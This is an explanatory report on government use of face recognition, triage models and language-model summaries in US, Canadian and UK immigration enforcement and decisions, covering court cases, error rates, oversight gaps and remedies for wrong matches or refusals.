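ICE uses the matching software through CBP and reports that it did not train, test or evaluate the models itself. According to DHS AI Explorer, a site that presents the department's AI inventory, the app went into operation on 20 May 2025. Its entry for the app lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the independent review as still in progress.

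The app has a sensible purpose. ICE told its officers by email to use it on people whose identity they did not know. Without it, an agent who has lawfully stopped someone with no papers must either accept the name the person gives or drive them to an office for fingerprinting.

A scan can also help a citizen. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes a complaint that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026. According to the complaint, Jesus Gutierrez told agents in Chicago that he was a citizen but had no identification on him. They handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face. They let him go after the scan confirmed his citizenship. The scan may have shortened his detention, but the agents had already handcuffed him for lacking a document that citizens have no general duty to carry.

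### One face among 200 million

Mobile Fortify searches a gallery of face images to find out who a person is, whereas a passport gate compares a traveller's face with one photograph. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* cites user manuals that describe a search of 200 million pictures. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though a single scan may not search them all.

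Because false matches multiply with the size of the gallery, the number to expect in one search is very different from that at a passport gate:

| Pictures compared | At one false match in a million | At one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (passport gate) | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 200 million | 200 | 2 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 12 |

These figures are rough because many people appear in the databases more than once, some algorithms don't make more errors as the gallery grows, and CBP could set a stricter threshold than either of these. The app may also search a shorter list for some purposes. Just Futures Law mentions a "Fortify the Border Hotlist", but DHS has not explained who is on it.

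If a person's photograph is not in the gallery the system searches, any match it returns is wrong. A citizen who has never applied for a passport may therefore run a higher risk of a false match than a frequent flyer. Poor photographs also raise the risk. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that photographs taken on the street with a phone are more likely to have faults than those CBP takes at the border.

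For these reasons, a candidate from a face search is a lead, a name for an investigator to check by other means. In a report on best practices, DOJ and DHS told local police to use such candidates only as leads and not as the sole basis for identifying someone.

### Two names for one woman

The best public evidence of how agents use the app comes from a court case in Oregon. ICE arrested a woman in Woodburn on 30 October 2025 and moved her to a detention centre in Washington State the same day. Court papers call her M-J-M-A-.

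Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that the officers used another app, Elite, which maps where people with an "immigration nexus" may live. That category can include immigrants who have since become citizens, and the court heard that Elite's leads were, "generally speaking", not accurate. One officer testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

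During the operation, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- with Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether it was her. When the officer took a second photograph, the app returned someone else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The officer also testified that the app showed no confidence score.

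A score would have helped the officer somewhat, because a low one would have shown that the match was weak. But a score measures only how similar the program rates the two pictures. In an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a face recognition expert explains that a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance that the match is correct.

The error became known because the officer took two pictures and then had to testify about them. After a single scan on the street, nothing may show that the name is wrong. One case cannot establish an error rate, and the Illinois complaint, which alleges more than 100,000 uses nationwide, does not give one. If one scan in 200 named the wrong person, 100,000 scans would have misidentified 500 people.

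Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that an image search could produce only a possible match and that nothing short of fingerprinting would provide certainty. Even a correct identification would not have been enough for a lawful arrest. An officer can make an immigration arrest without a warrant only with reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can obtain one. Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon had a practice of making such arrests without assessing the risk of escape in each case.

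### A face match against a birth certificate

In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had told lawmakers they considered a match in the face recognition app a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner. His statement appeared in 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*. DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

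Thompson's account is second-hand, and the officer in Oregon did not treat the first result as definitive. But when DHS had the chance to deny that officers may disregard a birth certificate, it did not.

An officer can reasonably doubt a birth certificate because it has no photograph. It shows that a named person was born in the United States, but not that the holder is that person. A face match can suggest who someone is but cannot establish their citizenship, which the app has to take from a record. If that record predates the person's naturalisation, as many of the files that caused errors in SAVE did, the app will display the wrong status even when the match is perfect. When the certificate and the app conflict, it is sensible to check further, for example by asking the state that issued the certificate.

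### What happened to the safeguards

CBP introduced face recognition at airports after years of pilot projects, rulemaking and privacy review, and citizens could show a document instead. ICE does not let people decline face recognition on the street. Under its privacy assessment, officers may use the app on anyone, regardless of citizenship. According to the Illinois complaint, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school in Aurora, and one said he was a citizen but had no identification. An agent then asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face.

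DHS's written rules had been stricter. In 2023 it issued Directive 026-11, which prohibited officers from using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement. The directive also required human examiners to review possible matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. Illinois says DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. The directive was still on the DHS website that day and disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. The app went into operation about three months later.

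In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), privacy and civil rights groups contrasted the use of matches as "definitive" with DHS's last known policy. That directive probably would not have prevented the mistake in Oregon, because the officer did look at the results and doubt them, but it would have given the woman's lawyers a written rule to cite.

### The lawsuits and the app's spread

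In February 2026 Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds that the particular person is likely to escape. It must also report regularly on such arrests. Government lawyers had argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director, telling agents to document that assessment, had already solved the problem. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order restricts arrests, so officers in Oregon may still use the app.

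In a suit directly challenging the scans, Illinois and Chicago argue that Congress allowed DHS to collect biometrics inside the country only after starting proceedings to remove someone, whereas agents now scan people first and look for a reason to detain them afterwards. Government lawyers said they would ask the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a valid claim, according to Mustafa (2026), in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

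More officers have gained access to face scans. Agents used Mobile Fortify throughout a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026, according to the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests.

CBP also released a simpler app for local police who help with immigration enforcement. It shows officers only an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. The app later disappeared from Google's app store, but ICE had its own plans for local police. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a version that is probably Mobile Fortify itself. More than a thousand agencies could receive it (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*), and some local police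 already had access by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). The simpler app is easier to use but removes a safeguard, because officers who see only an instruction can't compare the person with the candidate and have doubts, as the officer in Oregon could.

ICE's files on a person can also feed into CBP's border screening, according to court documents described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). The documents come from a lawsuit by people who observed ICE operations in Maine. Just Futures Law mentions reports that people lost fast-track airport privileges shortly after agents scanned their faces. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the scans caused the loss.

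### Citizens whom officials did not believe

Officials also mistake citizens for foreigners without any software. *Feds allow return of U.S. citizen deported after traffic stop* (Serrano, 2026), a Texas Tribune article, describes the case of Brian José Morales García, a 25-year-old who was born in Denver and grew up in Mexico. Police stopped a vehicle in which he was a passenger near Fredericksburg, Texas. He told officers that he was a citizen and had copies of his birth certificate and Social Security card at home in Austin. They did not believe him and called ICE, which deported him to Mexico in April 2026.

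DHS accused him of entering the country illegally. His Mexican identity document had a different spelling of his first name and a different birth date, which the Tribune traces to a clerk in Mexico. His lawyers sued and submitted hospital records, witness statements and a certified birth record from Colorado. The government let him return on 30 August, about four months after deporting him, and the lawsuit continues.

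Serrano's account gives no sign of a face scan or any other automated check. The officers gave their own first conclusion more weight than evidence they could have verified, the same mistake that Thompson's critics of the app fear from software.

*Documents support claim ICE has detained a mentally ill US citizen* (Foley, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a man whom ICE had held for nearly ten months by late October. He says he was born in Jamaica, but his mother and lawyers say he was born in Florida, and public records support them. He also held a US passport for 15 years. DHS alleges, without providing evidence, that he obtained it with a fraudulent birth certificate. ICE has no authority to detain citizens. When it detains them by mistake, it usually releases them within hours or days.

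Foley's findings suggest a cursory investigation and possibly a refusal to admit a mistake. Again, there is no sign that software caused the error. A face search might even have helped this man by finding his passport photograph, if officials accepted a match that supported citizenship as readily as one that counted against it. Withdrawing Mobile Fortify would therefore remove one source of false matches, but officials could still detain or deport someone before checking a plausible claim to citizenship. The app makes that problem worse by letting agents question far more people and by making a guess look like an official record.

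### Correcting a wrong match

A person whose face is scanned on the street has few options. They can tell the agent that the match is wrong and show a passport, which has a photograph and is evidence of citizenship. They can also ask for a fingerprint check. If the government holds the fingerprints of the person the app named, a comparison can rule out the match. But it cannot prove citizenship, and most people who have never been fingerprinted will get no result.

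If ICE detains the person, the fastest remedy is a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed one on the day of her arrest, and ICE released her within four days. A petition requires a lawyer who can act quickly and a family that knows where ICE has taken the person. Morales García's case took months because he was already in Mexico.

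The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask an agency to correct its files on them, but agencies can exempt many law enforcement records. Travellers who have trouble at airports or borders can apply to a DHS redress programme, but it was not designed for disputes about street scans. In June 2026, it was still unclear whether anyone could challenge a wrong match made by the version of the app meant for local police. Even a successful challenge may not remove the photograph, because DHS keeps photographs for 15 years even if they matched nobody.

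## Canada: sorting visa applications and drafting refusals

Canadian visa officers usually decide from a file, without meeting the applicant. Software affects which files they assess in full, how those files appear on the screen and, in at least one case, what a refusal letter said about the applicant's job. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department responsible, replies to critics that officers, not its tools, make every refusal.

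Public debate often mixes up three different tools:

| Tool | Kind of system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor-visa sorting model | Fixed rules, some written by officers and some derived from past decisions by machine learning | Approves eligibility in routine cases and sends the rest to officers |
| Chinook | A spreadsheet with no learned model | Shows many applications on one screen and offers standard reasons for refusal |
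| Generative AI | A large language model | Produces text, such as summaries |

The Senate of Canada's *Question Period — Immigration, Citizenship and Refugees* (2026) records an example of the confusion. In April 2026 a senator asked whether AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, could corrupt the sorting of applications. Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, had just said that AI sorts files, but he replied that "they are not triaging people". IRCC does sort applications with rules that came from machine learning. Those rules produce no text, so they cannot invent facts about an applicant and can only err by putting a file in the wrong queue.

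### How past decisions become rules

IRCC began using the sorting model in 2018 for online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the model to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada, as IRCC (2022) announced. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, by an immigration law firm, draws on government records to explain how staff build the rules:

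1. Experienced officers write rules that sort applications before the learned rules apply. According to Bellissimo Law Group, another immigration firm, these rules pick out complex cases.
2. Analysts load past applications and their outcomes into statistical software. It tries millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and looks for those that went with approval or refusal.
3. The software arranges the results as a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that puts each applicant into exactly one group.
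4. If officers decided past cases in a group consistently enough, the path to that group becomes an if-then rule.
5. Lawyers, policy staff and officers review the rules before IRCC uses them. The system cannot change them by itself.

According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, if the tool classes a new application as routine, it approves the applicant's eligibility without an officer assessing it. An officer then checks for security and criminal problems and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. A typical routine applicant is someone Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

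Suppose the software creates an approval rule only for groups with a past approval rate of at least 95%. If officers approved 980 of 1,000 earlier applicants who had visited Canada before, the software automatically approves the eligibility of new applicants like them. If officers approved only 900 of 1,000 first-time travellers with steady jobs, new applicants like them get a full assessment, although nine in ten will probably succeed. If 80 of the 100 refusals in the second group were mistakes, the approval rate should have been 98%, and that group should have qualified too. Past mistakes can therefore keep new applicants from getting automatic approval, even though the software doesn't refuse any applications.

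IRCC keeps the real rules secret to prevent fraud. It also sends a share of automatically approved files for full human review, which can show whether the rules are too lenient. This check is less useful for finding people whom the rules wrongly hold back, because it covers only files the tool approved.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined IRCC's own impact assessment of the model and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because its staff could explain it. That was a sensible choice, but applicants gain little from the tree's simplicity because they are not allowed to read its rules.

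The impact assessment says officers do not see the rules or the model's analysis of a file. But an officer who receives a file for full assessment may guess that the tool did not approve it. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says the department trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse.

A separate fraud tool uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed deception, and IRCC uses the patterns to select new applications for verification. IRCC says the results do not go directly to the officers who decide those applications.

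### Chinook and the Federal Court

Chinook, which officers have used since 2018, copies applicants' details from IRCC's main case system into an Excel spreadsheet. An officer can view many applications on one screen and complete administrative steps for a batch. Officers can also set "risk indicators" and keyword flags to pick out applications of concern. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one module contains prewritten reasons for refusal, which an officer can adapt to the applicant.

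IRCC is right that Chinook is not AI. The danger is that officers read the spreadsheet row instead of the documents. A message shown when officers open Chinook warns them against this and tells them to write their own note if the standard reasons do not fit. But Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. That would leave little time to read bank statements, an employer's letter and a study plan.

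Refused applicants have asked the Federal Court to rule against Chinook itself, with little success. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that IRCC had used AI, through Chinook, to reach its refusal. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important.

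Applicants do better in court when they show that an officer's reasons do not fit the evidence. Canadian courts expect an official's decision to be justified, transparent and intelligible. In *Safarian* (2023), the judge accepted that officers may use standard wording but set aside a study permit refusal because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly answered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. The judge noted that the officer had used Chinook but did not find that the tool had caused the mistake.

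This approach makes sense because a bad reason is equally bad whether an officer typed it or selected it from a menu. Applicants also do not have to understand the software to win. But an applicant who wants to prove that the tool caused an error needs to know what the officer saw, and IRCC has not always kept those records. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a study permit refusal without requiring the Chinook records, because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was already clear. The judge warned, however, that systematically deleting such records may not be best practice, especially where the software had shown risk indicators.

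### The refusal of Kémy Adé

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence while working as a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. In February 2026 IRCC refused her because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The refusal letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. According to *When AI gets it wrong*, a column by a Canadian lawyer (Powell, 2026), she had never done that work or mentioned it in her application.

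The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed it was the first time IRCC had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot summary by haroldbasset, quotes the newspaper's description of a disclaimer in the letter. The disclaimer said that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision.

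IRCC similarly told the newspaper that a human officer had made the decision and that AI had played no part in the decision-making. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) reports this reply but does not explain how the wrong duties got into the letter. Its headline calls Adé Nigerian, but the article says she is from France. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The reports from March and April do not give a final decision.

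Vukelic thinks the software "hallucinated" the job description, which is plausible because language models sometimes invent details. But the duties fit together as a description of a real trade, so the software or an officer may have taken them from another applicant's file. In either case, IRCC needs to compare generated summaries with the original documents. If the software or an officer mixed up two files, IRCC also needs to find the other applicant, whose application may contain an immunologist's duties.

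The department draws a fine line between using generative AI to support decisions on applications and using it for other tasks. In 2024 it told Parliament that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support these decisions (openparliament.ca, 2024). The briefing for the minister, dated 12 February 2026, says IRCC does not allow generative AI to support them, but lists "creating summaries" among its uses. It adds that IRCC had just launched an internal chatbot to help staff with writing, summarising and analysis. The reports on Adé's case do not say whether an officer used it.

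IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classifies summaries as low-risk administrative work that is "not part of the decision-making process". This may be true of a summary of a staff meeting, but IRCC refused Adé's application because of an incorrect description of her job duties. If generative AI wrote that description, it supplied the reason for the refusal, even though an officer made the decision.

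### How well people check machine output

If an officer did verify Adé's letter, that officer approved text describing an electrical worker in a letter about an immunologist. This seems hard to do after reading her employment documents, so the officer probably did not open them, or checked the generated text only against other text with the same mistake. Requiring officers to verify generated text does not help much unless they have to compare it with the original documents.

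One refusal cannot show how often such checks fail. In the US-funded face recognition experiment, volunteers accepted up to 21% of false matches even with both pictures in front of them. Checking a summary against a file is easier than comparing two similar faces, but the officer has to open the file first. The experiment could not measure whether people defer to a computer, because the volunteers did not see the software's conclusion.

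Evidence of deference among Canadian officers is weaker. Ziaie Moayyed, an experienced lawyer, believes that officers who see a high-risk flag start to look for reasons to refuse. This is her judgment, not a measured effect, and she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of files. IRCC could test for deference by giving trained officers a mix of correct summaries and summaries with planted errors, under normal time pressure, and counting how many errors they catch. Comparing their decisions with those of a second group working without summaries would show whether the software made decisions better or worse.

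### Language models as immigration officers

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) tested a more radical approach, letting a language model make the choice itself. Mao and Zhao gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, 10,000 pairs of invented immigrant profiles and told the models to act as US immigration officers and pick one person from each pair. The profiles varied in nine ways, including education, country of origin, work plans and earlier trips to the United States. Mao and Zhao then compared the models' choices with those of people who had played the same role in an earlier experiment.

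The models and the human participants all gave the most weight to an applicant's work plans, and they generally preferred people with more education. GPT-4 was 15.6% more likely to accept someone escaping persecution than someone joining family, compared with 11.6% for the human participants. The models always gave an answer.

On some points, though, the models were much more rigid. People were 28.7% less likely to choose an applicant who had once entered the country without permission, and GPT-3.5 was 34.7% less likely, but GPT-4 rejected such applicants almost every time. When the researchers asked both models to explain their choice between one pair of applicants, GPT-3.5 chose a childcare worker from the Philippines who spoke fluent English, while GPT-4 chose a gardener from China because the childcare worker had once entered illegally. A department that replaced one version with the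 other could therefore change who gets in without any change in the law.

Mao and Zhao conclude that the models could be useful but also show stereotypes about nationality and favour privileged groups. Their evidence for usefulness is limited, because agreement with human preferences does not make a decision lawful, and an officer normally decides whether one applicant meets a set of conditions rather than which of two people is better. The experiment also used short, accurate profiles, so it could not test whether a model would misread a long file, as may have happened in Adé's case. Newer models are far more capable, but they would still need to be tested for these problems on real files.

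### What applicants can find out

Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, of which only about 160 (5%) concerned visitor visas. The researchers grouped these by topic and compared them with the official account of the sorting model. They found that applicants used other people's results to try to work out hidden criteria, such as how much money to show in a bank account and whether a US visa would speed up the process.

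In one post, a user described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. IRCC refused the application, partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The user asked, "Is this not enough?" The refusal did not state what amount would have satisfied the officer.

IRCC's assessment covers data quality, bias testing and audit trails, but gives little detail about the features the model uses. IRCC rates the model's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the model only sorts files and approves eligibility. Applicants on Reddit, however, wrote about how waiting affected jobs, weddings and family visits. Das and colleagues argue that such assessments miss these effects, and that people's experience depends on their nationality and travel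 history even when the formal procedure is the same for everyone.

The study gives good evidence that some applicants do not understand their refusals. It does not show that the sorting model caused any of those refusals, and it may underrepresent people who were approved quickly, since they have less reason to post. IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Since 2025 it has also included officers' decision notes with refusal letters, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Those notes may explain the officer's view, but immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says the records applicants can obtain contain no simple indicator of whether automated sorting played a role.

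### The case for using more software

Officers also make inconsistent and biased decisions without AI. JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2026) describes inconsistent decisions on work permits. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits among French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. In 2023 the rate was 34%, compared with 38% for English-speaking Africans, according to IRCC. The sorting model for visitor visas cannot have caused that gap, because IRCC sorts study permit applications with rules that officers wrote (*Uses of technology across the department*, IRCC).

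A written rule treats identical files the same way, and auditors can test it on thousands of cases. Automation also saves time. IRCC reported in 2022 that the visitor-visa model let it assess eligibility in simple cases 87% faster. Its systems have assessed more than 7 million applications. Mario Bellissimo, a lawyer who worries about over-reliance on technology, told Daily Hive that automation had shortened processing times and let officers concentrate on harder cases.

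These are good reasons to automate simple approvals, but weaker reasons to let a model learn from old decisions, because a consistent model would also repeat the bias in those decisions. No independent review comparable to the committee's has examined whether the visitor-visa model produces uneven results, according to New Canadian Media. IRCC could publish approval rates and waiting times by nationality for each queue without revealing the rules.

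IRCC could also use generative AI to check refusals. A program could compare the job duties in a draft letter with those in the applicant's documents and hold the letter if they conflict. This would probably have caught the mistake in Adé's case. An occasional false alarm would take an officer a few minutes to resolve, whereas a false statement in a refusal can deprive an applicant of permanent residence.

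### What judicial review can repair

An applicant can ask IRCC to reconsider, as Adé did, or ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. The court examines whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. Powell notes that the court can set aside a refusal based on facts that are not in the file. The applicant then usually gets a new decision from another officer rather than a visa.

Judges can count an error against a decision without finding out whether a machine made it. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports a Federal Court case about a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The judge said a "phantom" citation had undermined the decision to take away his refugee status. An invented citation may suggest that a language model was used, but nobody has established that one produced it.

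Few applicants can use this remedy easily. Deadlines are short, and *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025) describes the cost of going to court as prohibitive for many. Applicants also have to notice the mistake. Adé spotted hers at once because she had never built a robot panel, but an applicant whose summary leaves out a helpful document may receive a refusal that sounds reasonable. Ansari says there is no formal way to challenge the sorting itself, so someone who waits months in the wrong queue may have no refusal to take to court.

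A successful case also fixes only one decision. The court in *Mehrara* did not order IRCC to change Chinook, and other applicants with the same problem would have to bring their own cases. A ruling can also come too late to help. One pregnant woman in the Reddit study wrote that IRCC had refused her parents' visitor visas and that she needed their help when her baby arrived in November. If a court set aside that refusal the following spring, her parents could get a new decision, but only after the birth.

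## United Kingdom: AI in asylum files, age disputes and removals

Kémy Adé could contest her Canadian refusal because the letter contained the false job description. In the UK, a large language model summarises an asylum claimant's interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. The claimant never sees the summary, and so has less information with which to contest a refusal.

The summary tool is one of four that the Home Office uses or is testing on people whose right to stay is in doubt:

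| Tool | Kind of system | Input | Output | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Case Summarisation | Large language model | Interview transcript | A short summary | Whether to grant asylum |
| Asylum Policy Search | Large language model | A caseworker's question and the Home Office's country notes | A written answer | Whether to grant asylum |
| Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) | Apparently fixed rules | Immigration records | A recommendation | Whom to detain, remove or cut off from services |
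| Facial age estimation | Learned model | A photograph | An estimated age | Whether to treat someone as a child |

The Home Office's defence is much the same for all four: the tool assists, and an official decides.

### How the asylum tools fit into a claim

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, describes how the Home Office decides asylum claims. An official interviews the claimant at length, and the Home Office keeps a recording and a typed transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker who may never have met the claimant then makes the decision.

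The caseworker applies a two-stage test. First, the claimant must show that they probably have a characteristic that puts them at risk, such as a religion or a political opinion, and that they fear persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the claimant goes back. The summary tool mainly affects the first stage, which depends on what the claimant said. The policy search tool mainly affects the second, because it uses the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country to answer questions.

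All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

### The Home Office's trial

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had the tools with colleagues who did not. Officials tried the summary tool in two offices during two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first period and 45 in the second, and 15 others worked without it each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The policy search trial took place in two other offices that autumn, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30.

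Caseworkers with an AI summary reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures are rough because caseworkers reported their own times and the Home Office picked offices based on availability.

Before any caseworker saw the summaries, technical specialists read all of them and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. That is reassuring about the summaries that passed, but the trial did not test the effect of flawed ones, which nobody removes beforehand in everyday work.

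The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is probably six caseworkers. In the same survey, 77% felt the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out those references to keep the trial simple.

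The Home Office tested the policy search tool less thoroughly. Of 39 users who answered a survey, 79% were confident that its answers matched the country notes and 5%, or two people, were not. The barristers point out that this measures confidence rather than accuracy. The Home Office could have measured accuracy by asking the tool questions with known answers and counting the mistakes.

### Checks since the rollout

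Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 45 of them, or 22%, failed a first review. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30. If the second review is more accurate, the failure rate for all 203 is 15%.

Both figures are higher than the 9% in the trial, but the tool has not necessarily got worse, because the specialists may have used a different standard. If they chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate on first review is probably between 17% and 28%. A sample of 203 is large enough to estimate an error rate, although Open Rights Group objects that it covers only about 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 cases handled in that period. The problem is that caseworkers still received the unchecked summaries,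 of which about 150 to 220 in every 1,000 would have failed.

The marking scheme is also lenient about omissions. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, cites a Home Office reply to an information request. According to the reply, a summary fails if specialists find it no use for getting to know the case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A specialist could still reject a summary with a serious gap as useless, but one that reads well and omits a single decisive answer might pass.

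Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. In April a minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

The tools have not obviously sped up the asylum system as a whole, and the 23 minutes saved is small compared with the months people wait. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing or policy changes could explain this, so these figures are not evidence that the tools slowed the process.

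### How an omission can change a finding on credibility

Suppose a man says early in his interview that police arrested him in March and beat him. Sixty questions later, he explains that the interpreter combined two arrests into one, and that police beat him after the second, in May. The interview summary mentions only March, but his doctor's letter dates his injuries to May. A caseworker who relies on the summary sees a contradiction and may conclude that he invented the beating.

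The man said everything in that summary, so checking it for invented facts would not reveal the mistake. The mistake could still decide his claim, because if the caseworker does not believe him at the first stage of the test, the evidence about his country hardly matters.

The barristers cite research showing that language models tend to neglect the middle of long documents and have trouble with ambiguity and implied meaning. Asylum interviews contain plenty of both, especially when a claimant is ashamed of what happened or speaks through an interpreter. Most of that research dates from 2024, and newer models are much better, but the Home Office's tool runs on a model from that same year.

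The barristers suggest that software could avoid much of this risk by indexing the transcript instead of writing new text. It could, for example, list the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. An index can also miss a passage, but the caseworker has to read the claimant's own words to use it.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they will see the man's correction about the two arrests.

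Illingworth doubts that caseworkers can both read the transcript and save 23 minutes, since the saving came out of the time they spent on the transcript. That doubt is mostly justified. A summary can help a caseworker read faster when returning to a file after several weeks, and the Home Office designed the tool partly for that purpose. But nearly a third of the time is a lot to save while reading the same pages carefully, so some caseworkers probably skimmed. People also miss errors in machine output even when they check it, as the face recognition volunteers did.

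The Home Office regularly checks the quality of decisions, including whether the caseworker considered every document. Illingworth notes that these checks do not cover the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers have no duty to check the generated text against the original. A log of which transcript pages a caseworker opened, and for how long, would settle much of this argument. The barristers recommend such an audit trail.

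### Telling claimants, and the legal opinion

The Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses the tools on their cases. In reply to an information request, it said this was because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript.

The barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, signed their opinion in February 2026 and Open Rights Group published it in March. They do not argue that language models have no place in asylum work, and they accept that no problem arises if the caseworker properly considers all the original evidence. Their case is that the Home Office has not done enough to make sure of this. They reach four main conclusions:

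- A caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, which would make the decision unlawful.
- The Home Office has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their bias and the alternatives before relying on them, and appears not to have done so adequately.
- Fairness requires it to tell claimants about the tools and show them the output. Failing to do so is likely to be unlawful.
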